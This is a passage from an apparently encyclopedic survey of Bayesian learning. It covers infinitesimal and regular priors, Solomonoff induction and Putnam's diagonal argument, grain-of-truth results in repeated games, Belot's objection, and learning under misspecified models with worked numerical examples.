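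Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that the two events differ. Only one sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads on every toss from the second onwards, because the first toss can go either way. On this view, Williamson's example refutes the assumption that shifting an infinite series of tosses by one place leaves its probability unchanged, and regularity survives. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers, who developed a theory of regular infinitesimal probabilities, objected that Williamson had mixed up two models. A model that starts at the first toss and another that starts at the second can give their all-heads events the same probability, but it doesn't follow that the two events are equally probable within one model.

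Both replies show that a consistent theory can assign the two events different probabilities, but neither removes the reason for thinking the probabilities should be equal. The two series of tosses are physically alike except for when they start, and the laws of physics appear to be the same at every moment. A defender of regularity therefore has to say that the chance of an endless run of heads depends on when it begins, or on something other than the laws and the local circumstances.

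Easwaran adds that attempts to calculate an infinitesimal value for x fail. If the tosses continued beyond all the ordinary whole numbers, up to an infinitely large hyperreal number N, the probability that all of them land heads would be 1/2^N, which is infinitesimal. x must be at least that large, because the longer series includes all the ordinary tosses. But this holds for every infinitely large N, and for any infinitesimal, some such N makes 1/2^N larger. So x would have to be larger than every infinitesimal but smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists.

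Parker's argument in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* involves a single dart thrown at a round board. One line runs from the centre of the board to its edge, another lies one radian further round, and so on forever. No two lines coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and 2π is irrational. Rotating the whole set by one radian moves each line to where the next one was, so the rotated set is the original without its first line. Regular probabilities give that missing line a nonzero probability, so the rotated set must have a lower probability than the original. Regular probabilities therefore cannot treat all directions alike, however poor the thrower's aim.

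The same trouble arises for sets that do not overlap, so it can't be resolved by saying that the original set should be more probable because it contains the rotated one. One example is the set of every second line, starting with the first. Rotating this set by one radian gives the lines in between, and rotating it again gives the starting set without its first line. The final set must be less probable than the starting set, so at least one of the two rotations changed the probability, although each moved the set to entirely new positions. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers again object that the argument confuses two models, but the argument needs only one model and the assumption that the throw is perfectly symmetric. Defenders can deny that any throw is perfectly symmetric, but that is harder to maintain for someone who, like these three, wants a theory that makes sense of imaginary cases such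 as a fair infinite lottery.

Alexander Pruss's 2013 argument does not assume symmetry. For any system of hyperreals, there is a set of outcomes with more members than the system has numbers. Once these outcomes are put in a suitable order, each one has a corresponding set of all the outcomes before it. Each later set contains every earlier set and at least one extra outcome. Under regularity the extra outcome has a positive probability, so every set needs a different probability. There are more sets than numbers, so some possible outcome must have a probability of zero.

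Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race in which defenders bring in more numbers and critics respond with more possibilities. He says that, given Pruss's theorem, the critics can always win. Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that we can choose the numbers after we know the set of outcomes. The natural numbers are fine for counting apples even though they can't measure the size of every infinite set, and a number system can likewise suit one set of outcomes without suiting all of them. For any set of outcomes, some hyperreal system is large enough to supply regular probabilities, and these can match any given real-valued probabilities to within an infinitesimal.

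Hofweber's reply to Pruss's theorem works as long as the possibilities form a set. Hájek suggests that the possibilities a person can entertain may be too many to form a set, in which case there would be no set of outcomes to choose the numbers for. The reply also doesn't answer Williamson's and Parker's arguments, because those arguments work in every system of hyperreals.

Easwaran also doubts that anyone's credences could be infinitesimal. If physical facts fix a person's credences, and real numbers describe all those facts, then infinitesimal credences would require a function from real numbers to hyperreal ones. Proving in standard set theory that such a function exists requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and credences is that complex. A defender of infinitesimal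 credences could reject the assumptions about physics or the mind, but regularity alone would be an odd reason to do so.

### Why an infinitesimal prior does not bring recovery

Suppose that all these objections fail and infinitesimal credences make sense. For a learner, it still matters whether an infinitesimal prior can grow, and ordinary evidence cannot make it grow enough. Since "A and B" is never more probable than A,

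P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) ≤ P(A) / P(B).

If P(A) is infinitesimal and P(B) is, say, 0.001, the posterior of A given B is at most 1,000 times P(A), which is still infinitesimal. The same holds for any positive real value of P(B).

In the raven example, a million black ravens were enough to overcome the law's prior of one in a million. If the learner had started with an infinitesimal prior, the same evidence would still leave the law's probability below every positive real number. The law's initial deficit in bits would be infinite, and so would the upper bound on the learner's total log loss.

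An infinitesimal credence can rise to a non-infinitesimal one only on evidence that itself had zero or infinitesimal credence. An observer who gives an infinitesimal prior to the hypothesis that a coin is two-headed will change their mind after seeing that both sides are heads, but not after any finite run of heads. The same is true of someone who gives the hypothesis zero credence and has primitive conditional probabilities. Easwaran concludes that stubbornness is no reason to favour infinitesimals over zeros, since both respond to ordinary evidence in the same way.

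So a nonzero credence is not enough for recovery if it can be infinitesimal. The learner needs a positive real prior for a hypothesis like the two-headed coin or the law about ravens, but not for an exact bias. Pruss (2021) is similarly selective in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*. Pruss notes that the infinite coin tosses and continuous spinners of this debate do not come up in scientific practice. Other zero-probability cases do, and Pruss argues that we can handle them by choosing an ordinary real-valued probability function that is regular enough.

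### Certainty about the evidence

Conditionalisation is hard to reconcile with regularity. Someone who conditionalises on B ends up with credence one in B and zero in its negation, even though B could usually have been false. Lewis avoided the conflict by requiring regularity only of a person's initial credences, before any evidence. Greco finds this restriction hard to justify, because people know in advance that they sometimes become certain of things by mistake. If it is dogmatic to rule out a possibility at the start, it seems just as dogmatic to rule it out later because of an observation that might have been wrong.

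Easwaran points out that the doxastic version of the principle creates no formal conflict if learning B makes a person certain of B. Not-B is then no longer a possibility for them, so it may have a credence of zero. But this doesn't help someone who has misread the evidence.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different updating rule for experiences that make a proposition more or less probable without making it certain. If an experience changes a person's credence in B to q, their new credence in any A is

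q × P(A | B) + (1 − q) × P(A | not B).

When q is one, this is ordinary conditionalisation.

Suppose the first observer of the stranger's coins, who gave the two-headed coin a prior of 1/3, sees a single toss in poor light and becomes 90% confident that it landed tails. The two-headed coin has a probability of zero given tails and 1/2 given heads, so by Jeffrey's rule the observer's new credence in it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. If the observer then clearly sees ten heads in a row, that credence rises to about 0.98. An observer who had conditionalised on "tails" would have given the two-headed coin a credence of zero, and the ten heads could not have raised it.

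Jeffrey's rule lets a learner update on evidence without becoming certain of it, but it cannot raise a hypothesis's credence from zero. If P(A) is zero and both B and its negation have positive credences, then both conditional credences in the formula are zero, and so is any average of them. The rule also doesn't fix Lewis's argument from learning, because it too uses conditional credences and so requires primitive conditional credences whenever B starts at zero.

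### Learners with limited time and memory

Greco has another objection that does not involve infinity. Regularity requires a person to assign some probability to every coherent hypothesis, including that they are a brain in a vat, and then to update all of these probabilities. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Good approximations exist for many cases, but Greco argues that people can reason with probabilities only because they first narrow the problem down.

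A poker player, for instance, considers which of the 52 standard cards an opponent may hold. The player's model doesn't include an "earl of quills", so the player gives that card a probability of zero, although one can coherently imagine a practical joker slipping one into the pack. Greco holds that being open-minded here means being ready to replace the model if a strange card turns up. Greco admits that this is vague, because nobody has a good account of how people choose such models or decide when to abandon them.

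## Can one prior cover every hypothesis?

No prior can give positive probability to every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, because there are as many of these sequences as there are possible biases of a coin. But a computer program is a finite string of symbols, so all possible programs can be put in one list. A prior can therefore give positive probability to every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program prints. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior of this kind in 1964.

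### Solomonoff's prior

Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints zeros and ones that it cannot erase. If the program comes from tosses of a fair coin, any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's prior probability for a string b is the probability that the computer's output begins with b:

P(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

The sum runs over every program ρ whose output begins with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the number of bits the computer has to read before it prints b. Short programs contribute most. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than one. Neth describes two repairs: rescaling the probabilities, or treating the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends.

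A sequence generated by a 100-bit program has a prior of at least 2^(−100), so the learner's total log loss on it is at most 100 bits. If the learner always guesses the more probable bit, it makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. The prior also covers chance processes that a program can describe, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. For each of these processes, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

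Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this approach as a general solution to the problem of induction. They argue that one can recast any inductive problem as predicting the next item in a sequence. The prior follows both Epicurus, who said to keep every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

The prior depends on the programming language, but changing the language costs only a constant factor. Suppose a program of c bits, written in language A, can run any program written in language B. Putting that interpreter in front of a B program makes an A program that is c bits longer and prints the same thing. So for every string b,

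P_A(b) ≥ 2^(−c) × P_B(b).

If c is 1,000, the total log loss of a learner using language A never exceeds that of a learner using language B by more than 1,000 bits. An interpreter also exists in the other direction, so each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the two learners' forecasts merge.

However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones forever" is a single short command and "zeros forever" takes a long program. After ten zeros, a learner using that language would expect a 1. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that changing the language can change the probability of any given sequence by any factor.

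Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success. One can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length, by listing the hypotheses and giving them any positive weights that a program can compute. The learner succeeds because every computable hypothesis has a positive prior. Giving short programs more weight affects how soon the learner succeeds on a particular sequence, but not whether it eventually succeeds.

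No program can compute Solomonoff's prior. Adding up the terms for b requires knowing which programs ever print b. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be about to print b or may be stuck in a loop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ) for each one that prints b. This total rises towards the true value, but nobody can know how close it is.

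### Putnam's diagonal argument

In a 1963 critique of Carnap's logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no better design could avoid this problem. He required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can do both.

For any learner whose predictions a program can compute, we can build an infinite sequence of bits that the learner predicts badly. The first bit is 0. Each later bit is 1 if the learner, given the bits so far, assigns a probability below 1/2 to a 1, and 0 otherwise.

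The resulting sequence is computable, because each step uses only the learner's computable prediction. From the second bit on, the learner never gave the bit that came up a probability above 1/2, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2^(−(n−1)). This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the learner gives the whole sequence a prior of zero.

A program that can only approximate the learner's predictions may never establish that one of them is exactly 1/2. At each step, the program can instead write a bit whose probability it has found to be below 0.6. The learner's probability for the first n bits is then below 0.6^n, so it still goes to zero as n grows.

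Laplace's rule, by which the probability of a 1 after n bits is (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2), gives a simple example.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, but the learner never detects the pattern. After each 0, it gives another 0 a slightly higher probability than a 1, and after each 1, it gives the two equal probabilities. It gives the first 20 bits a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, lower than the 1 in 1.05 million that someone certain of a fair coin would give them. Lindley found the same problem in the scientist who allowed a coin any bias but ruled out any effect of earlier tosses on later ones.

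If we add the missing hypothesis, the learner can learn the alternating sequence, but Putnam's procedure then produces a different sequence, which the learner can't learn. Suppose the learner gives the alternating sequence a prior of 0.01 and Laplace's rule the other 0.99. After 0 and 1, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.47, so the procedure writes a 1. This refutes the added hypothesis and leaves the learner with only Laplace's rule. The full sequence is 0110 followed by 01 repeated forever.

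Every further repair has the same result as long as the learner remains computable. So every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Solomonoff's prior avoids this only because no program can compute its predictions, and so no program can carry out Putnam's procedure against it.

Sterkenburg shows that no program can even approximate the predictions from below, although a program can approximate the prior itself this way. Suppose such a program existed. We could use it to build a sequence, starting with 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so the learner's probability of another 1 must eventually rise above 1/2, and the program will eventually detect this. We then write a 0 and go back to writing 1s until the program again detects a probability above 1/2, repeating this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the learner gives each of its infinitely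 many 0s a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that Solomonoff's prior learns every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist. A program can still produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but they may move away from it at any stage.

Solomonoff's prior also leaves out uncomputable hypotheses. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". A defender can answer that people can use only computable methods of prediction, and that Solomonoff's learner succeeds wherever any of those does. On every sequence, computable or not, its total log loss exceeds that of any given computable method by at most a constant. But Solomonoff's learner is itself uncomputable, so by the same standard people can't use it.

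### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's prior object that it depends on an arbitrary choice of language and that nobody can compute it. Its defenders answer the first objection by saying that versions based on different languages converge, and the second by saying that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers, because computable approximations need not converge.

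By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can each give a positive prior to a sequence that the other excludes. Neither is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and they are not guaranteed to merge. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it must give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

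The two observers of the stranger's coins are a simple case. The one who gave the two-headed coin a prior of 1/3 thought from the start that there was a one in three chance of an endless run of heads, which would make their beliefs differ more and more.

Neth considers several responses, one of which is that defenders could accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. These would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

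A defender could also say that the approximations are only tools for calculating, while the person's real credences come from Solomonoff's prior. Neth doubts that anyone could have such credences. Whether someone could depends on what makes it true that a person has a particular prior, but a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one.

Another defence treats Solomonoff's prior as an ideal to approximate, even if nobody can reach it. Sterkenburg replies that this gives very little guidance, because any computable method approximates some version of the prior, given a suitable choice of language and limits on computing time. The advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg makes the same objection to recent deep learning work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that certain neural networks favour functions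 with short descriptions and saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. In Sterkenburg's view, the finding identifies one particular bias, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who claims that the prior is universal, but much less so for someone who only wants a broad one. As Neth says, subjective Bayesians already accept that a prior contains substantive assumptions. A computable prior can also be very broad. For example, it can give positive probability to every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit within n² steps. Putnam's procedure still produces a sequence that defeats this learner, but computing that sequence must take longer than the limit allows. A learner must therefore give some patterns zero probability, but these can all be patterns that take very many steps to compute.

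### Learners that predict one another

Zero priors are harder to confine when a learner has to predict another learner. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides match, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher predicts the opponent's next move from past moves and shows the side it considers more probable. An opponent who can compute those predictions will show the other side. The opponent's moves then form exactly Putnam's sequence, to which the matcher's prior gave probability zero.

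Suppose players repeat a game forever, each choosing the best strategy according to their own beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called the "grain of truth", they learn to predict one another. Their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

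The problem is to find a set of strategies that meets this condition. If players give probability only to strategies in the set, the best response to those beliefs must also be in the set, or the other players will have given it probability zero. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small set that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each always gains in the short run by defecting. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone has defected. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of them is a best response. However, the set contains no strategy that forgives a defection, so these players would be unprepared for an opponent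 who does.

The economist John Nachbar argued that larger sets run into trouble. In games such as matching pennies, Nachbar showed that no set of strategies can satisfy four conditions together:

- Players learn to predict any opponent who uses a strategy in the set.
- The set remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For each randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some minimum probability.
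- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows why these conditions conflict. If the matcher's best response is deterministic and the set allows swapped names, the set also contains a strategy for the opponent that performs the same calculation and shows the other side. The matcher loses every round against this opponent, so it cannot have learned to predict the opponent's moves, because then it would be winning.

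Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a large set that does contain a grain of truth. Its strategies are programs that can toss coins and consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do. A program can query the oracle about whether any program, including itself, has more than a given probability of taking some action. The answer must be correct if the true probability is above or below that figure, but it may be random if the two are equal.

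This freedom to answer at random blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to show heads, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads half the time, and the oracle's answers are consistent with its rules. Some programs never finish, and the oracle also assigns their missing probabilities.

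The set contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs spread over the whole set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's main result is that players who use Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibria, even if they do not know the game at the start. Such a player picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by posterior probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player explore, whereas an ordinary Bayesian might consider exploration too dangerous.

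Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known game, and they supply that proof. They also explain that the construction avoids Nachbar's result by breaking the condition on deterministic strategies. One randomising strategy in the set consults the oracle about a different program in each round and does the opposite of what that program would do. It eventually reaches every deterministic strategy in the set, and in that round the deterministic strategy takes an action to which the randomising strategy gives probability zero. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually show each side about half the time.

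The construction has serious limits. Every player must consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A program can approximate the answers of some reflective oracles, but it cannot determine when an approximation is good enough. The result also depends on exact ties. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if random real numbers slightly perturb the payoffs in matching pennies, the players almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of hypotheses is countable and so does not allow arbitrary perturbations. The theorems are therefore consistent, but the convergence result does not cover games with such payoffs. Finally, an equilibrium may be bad for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with a grain of truth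 may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Putnam's argument concerns what a learner can predict. Belot asks what learners must believe about their own chances of success. He considers questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a sequence is periodic or whether it eventually becomes constant.

Suppose a learner has to judge whether a sequence will eventually consist only of zeros. It gives a prior of 1/2 to an endless series of fair coin tosses and 1/2 to series in which the tossing stops at some point and zeros follow forever. If the tossing does stop, the learner gives a probability of 1/2 to there being no tosses before the zeros, 1/4 to one toss, 1/8 to two, and so on.

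Suppose the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, with zeros everywhere else. By the end of each run of zeros, the learner's credence that the rest will be zeros has risen to about 0.57. The next 1 reduces it, to 0.06 at position 4 and 0.001 at position 10. The sequence never settles into zeros, but the learner's credence that it will settle rises above a half infinitely often. Belot says such a sequence "flummoxes" the learner.

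This sequence is computable, so a learner with Solomonoff's prior would learn to predict it. But Belot proves that, for questions of this kind, every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. For open-minded priors, failure is even typical in the topological sense that Freedman used. A prior is open-minded about a question if, whatever the data so far, some further data would raise the credence to a half or more and other data would lower it below a half. Any finite start can therefore be continued in a way that changes the learner's mind again, so the sequences on which it changes its mind only finitely often form a meagre set.

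Non-Bayesian methods fail on these problems too. Belot's objection is that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed, because by Doob's theorem the learner gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails. Someone might choose a prior, see how many sequences it would fail on, and think there is some chance of encountering one of them. Belot argues that this modesty is reasonable but that no prior permits it.

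Belot anticipates two answers. Bayesians might dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that all experience is a dream. But these are ordinary sequences of data, and observation eventually refutes every wrong one. Bayesians might also say that rational people should not have open-minded priors about such questions. Belot replies that someone studying a physical system that may be either chaotic or periodic has good reason never to settle the matter on finite evidence. A related problem affects all priors. If it snows exactly when a forecaster gives snow a probability below a half, as in Putnam's procedure, the forecaster will be badly calibrated forever, yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being well calibrated.

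Belot's charge applies when both answers to a question about an infinite sequence remain possible whatever the learner has seen. It does not apply to the question of whether three 1s in a row will ever appear, because they do appear in a topologically typical sequence, and the learner becomes certain as soon as it sees them.

Jessi Cisewski-Kehe and co-authors are among those who reply, with good reason, that topological typicality is the wrong standard for probabilities. In a topologically typical sequence, the running share of 1s keeps swinging arbitrarily close to 0 and then arbitrarily close to 1. Anyone who assigned probability 1 to every topologically typical set would have to be certain that an ordinary coin would behave this way. But Belot's complaint does not depend entirely on typicality, because a learner might reasonably want to give failure a small positive probability, and Doob's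 theorem rules out even that.

Huttegger (2022) shares this worry in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, even without the topological argument. Huttegger criticizes standard probability theory for treating all questions about the infinite future alike, whether or not finite data can bring the learner close to the answer. Huttegger instead proposes using sequences of ν bits, where ν is larger than every ordinary whole number, and giving each sequence a positive probability that may be infinitesimal.

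In this setting, a learner's credences converge to the truth, except with infinitesimal probability, if and only if infinitely late data would give it essentially no new information about the question. Suppose the bits come from a fair coin and the question is whether the last one is a 1. The learner knows in advance that its credence will stay at 1/2 until the final toss. A learner can therefore give failure a probability greater than infinitesimal on questions it expects finite data can't settle, which is the modesty Belot wanted.

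The drawback is that the learner has to replace ordinary infinite sequences, which have no last bit, with a different model. Huttegger also acknowledges that whether a question is beyond the reach of finite data depends on the learner's own prior, so an overconfident person can still be certain of success. In an earlier reply, Huttegger instead treated hypotheses as the same if no finite amount of data could distinguish them, an approach Huttegger now describes as explaining the worry away. Others have changed the rules for credences. Brian Weatherson allows imprecise credences, and Adam Elga gives up countable additivity. Both changes let a Bayesian doubt that they will converge to the truth.

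## What happens when the truth has been given zero probability?

Putnam's argument implies that every learner a computer can run gives zero probability to some possible truths, and most learners exclude far more than they have to. For example, fitting a straight line to data rules out every curve. Bayes's rule still produces an answer after each observation when the truth has been excluded, but it only compares the remaining hypotheses with one another. Because it makes their probabilities sum to one, a learner can become almost certain of one of them even if all are false.

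In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out which false hypotheses gain. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution t. The log odds of a hypothesis a against a rival b then change, on average, by

KL(t, b) − KL(t, a)

per observation. If a is closer to the truth in KL divergence, this number is positive, and the odds in favour of a grow exponentially. Berk's theorem extends the comparison to the whole hypothesis space. As Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, state it, the posterior concentrates with probability one around the set of hypotheses in the prior's support that are closest to the truth in KL divergence. When the support contains the truth, the closest hypothesis is the truth itself.

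The theorem needs regularity conditions on the hypotheses and the prior. With finitely many possible outcomes, it is enough for the prior to give neighbourhoods of any fixed size at least some minimum probability throughout its support. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the concentration is then exponentially fast. With infinitely many outcomes, the conditions are generally stricter than when the hypotheses include the truth. De Blasi and Walker's test for smooth densities raises the prior probabilities of small balls to a power and adds them up. When the truth is excluded, the total must be finite for every small power instead of just one. They find that some common priors pass this stricter test as easily as the ordinary one. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends Berk's result to data that depend on earlier data, such as a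 weather record. Its conditions involve the true process as well as the prior, so a learner cannot check them by looking at the prior alone.

### A coin with two permitted biases

Fudenberg and colleagues use a hypothesis space in which a coin's probability of heads can only be 1/4 or 3/4, with equal priors. A head is three times as probable under 3/4 as under 1/4, and a tail is three times as probable under 1/4 as under 3/4, so the posterior odds of 3/4 against 1/4 are 3^(heads − tails).

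If the true bias is 0.6, a typical record of 100 tosses has 60 heads and 40 tails. The odds in favour of 3/4 over 1/4 are then 3^20, or about 3.5 billion to one. Berk's theorem implies this outcome, because 3/4 is closer to the truth (0.054 nats) than 1/4 is (0.274 nats). The learner correctly favours 3/4 over 1/4, but it is wrong to be nearly certain that the bias is 3/4, and another hundred tosses will typically multiply the odds by another 3.5 billion. A coin with a bias of 3/4 would land heads 60 times or fewer in only about one in 1,500 such runs, but Bayes's rule doesn't use this probability, so detecting the problem requires a separate check.

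The harm depends on how the learner uses its belief. An even-money bet on heads is favourable whether the probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.75. But if a bet wins £1 on heads and loses £2 on tails, a learner that believes the probability is 0.75 expects to gain 25p per toss. If the true probability is 0.6, it loses an average of 20p per toss instead, and will keep making the same mistake however long it plays.

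A learner can also converge more slowly on the best false hypothesis than it would on the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with a similar coin. When the true bias is 0.6, the hypothesis 1/4 is still level with or ahead of 3/4 after 50 tosses about one time in ten. If the true bias were 3/4, that would happen about one time in 8,000.

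A fair coin produces a different failure, because both hypotheses are then equally far from the truth, at 0.144 nats. Each head raises the log odds by ln 3 and each tail lowers them by the same amount, so the log odds form a random walk without drift. After n tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around √n, and the odds are 3 to the power of that difference. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that the learner is more than 99.8% sure of one bias or the other. With probability one, the walk also returns to zero infinitely often, and the learner keeps swinging forever between near-certainty of one bias and near-certainty of the other. This is consistent with Berk's theorem, which guarantees only that the posterior concentrates on the set of closest hypotheses. Here that set has two members, and the theorem does not determine how the posterior divides between them.

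### Intervals that are too narrow

A learner can find the right value and still be wrong about how precisely it knows that value. For example, suppose a faulty recorder writes down the result of each coin toss ten times. The learner has a uniform prior on the coin's bias but assumes that all the entries are independent, so it gives the truth zero probability. The closest hypothesis still has the right bias, so the posterior concentrates there, but it is too narrow because the learner counts each toss as ten.

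After 1,000 tosses, however, the learner updates as if it had seen 10,000. Its 95% credible interval, a range to which it gives a posterior probability of 0.95, is about a third as wide as it should be. If the experiment were repeated many times, such intervals would contain the true bias only about 46% of the time. More tosses would narrow the intervals without raising that percentage.

Intervals can also mislead when the model of the data is right but the prior does not match how the unknown quantities arise. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) adjusts credible regions so that they contain the true values at the stated rate, whatever those values are. This guarantee assumes a correct model of the data, so it does not cover the faulty recorder.

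### Poor prediction and reduced learning rates

Grünwald and van Ommen found that a small and common error in a standard model can ruin its predictions for a long time. Their learner predicts a number y from up to 50 other numbers, called covariates, using a linear formula plus random noise. It must also learn how many covariates to use. Only the first four matter. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

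To make that assumption false, the experimenters tossed a fair coin to choose the type of each data point. Half the points were "easy", with y and all the covariates exactly zero. The other half followed the true formula, with a noise variance of 1/20. The learner's hypothesis space included the correct formula combined with a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two types of point. Of all the hypotheses in the space, this one was closest to the truth in KL divergence and had the smallest expected squared error.

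A learner should therefore do well by converging on the best hypothesis. But for the first 100 data points, the learner's squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It favoured formulas with too many covariates and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 possible covariates than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the same learner performed very well, and the extra covariates did no harm.

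The pattern suggests that with unlimited covariates the learner would never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that such a permanent failure can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

This failure is consistent with the limit on total log loss, which holds relative to any hypothesis with a positive prior, true or false. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner had a low log loss because it averaged many formulas that agree about y when the covariates are all zero and disagree elsewhere. The average forecast is therefore narrow at the all-zero points and wide at the others, which imitates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis in the space allows. This imitation lowers the log loss even though the formulas being averaged predict y badly.

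Their remedy is to make the learner respond less strongly to data:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The exponent η is the learning rate. When η is 1, the update is Bayes's rule, at 1/2 each data point counts for half, and at 0 the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a series of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log loss of predicting each point with one hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total. Because SafeBayes scores hypotheses one at a time, a posterior's score doesn't improve when its hypotheses predict well only in combination. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing the rate gave values that were too high and did not solve the problem.

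SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given accuracy with the uneven noise as with constant noise. That is roughly the best possible result, since half the points carried almost no information. In a simpler version of the problem that used polynomials of a single variable, SafeBayes settled on a rate of about 0.4. With constant noise, it was usually slightly worse than ordinary updating.

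Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and they say more study is needed to learn whether real data behave the same way. The effect was smaller when the easy points varied a little. With one standard prior, there was little effect until they increased the share of easy points.

Lowering the learning rate does not give an excluded truth any probability either. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the learner with two permitted biases favors 3/4 by 9 to 1 at a rate of 0.1, which is much more reasonable than the original 3.5 billion to 1. But as the tosses continue, it still becomes certain of 3/4. With a fair coin, it still swings between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other, though reaching a given level of confidence takes a hundred times as many tosses.

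### When actions determine the data

In all these cases, the data would have been the same whatever the learner believed. But a learner that acts on its beliefs influences what it sees, so a false belief can lead to actions whose results support it.

Economists use Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, to describe the actions a learner may settle on. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief that gives probability only to the hypotheses closest to the data that action generates.

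*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) gives the example of a seller who produces either 1 or 2 units. A competitor sees the choice and then also produces 1 or 2. The competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller is certain that the competitor does not react. The seller's profit is a × (4.5 − a − y), where a is the seller's output and y is the competitor's.

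A seller who keeps producing 1 earns 1.83 on average and sees the competitor produce 2 two-thirds of the time. Against a competitor who always behaved that way, producing 2 would earn only 1.67, so the seller keeps producing 1. Producing 2 would actually earn 2.33, but the seller's belief predicts the competitor's output perfectly as long as the seller produces 1, so no amount of data will expose the mistake. Producing 2 is also an equilibrium. Whatever probabilities the seller starts with over the competitor's possible behaviour, each output has some chance of becoming permanent.

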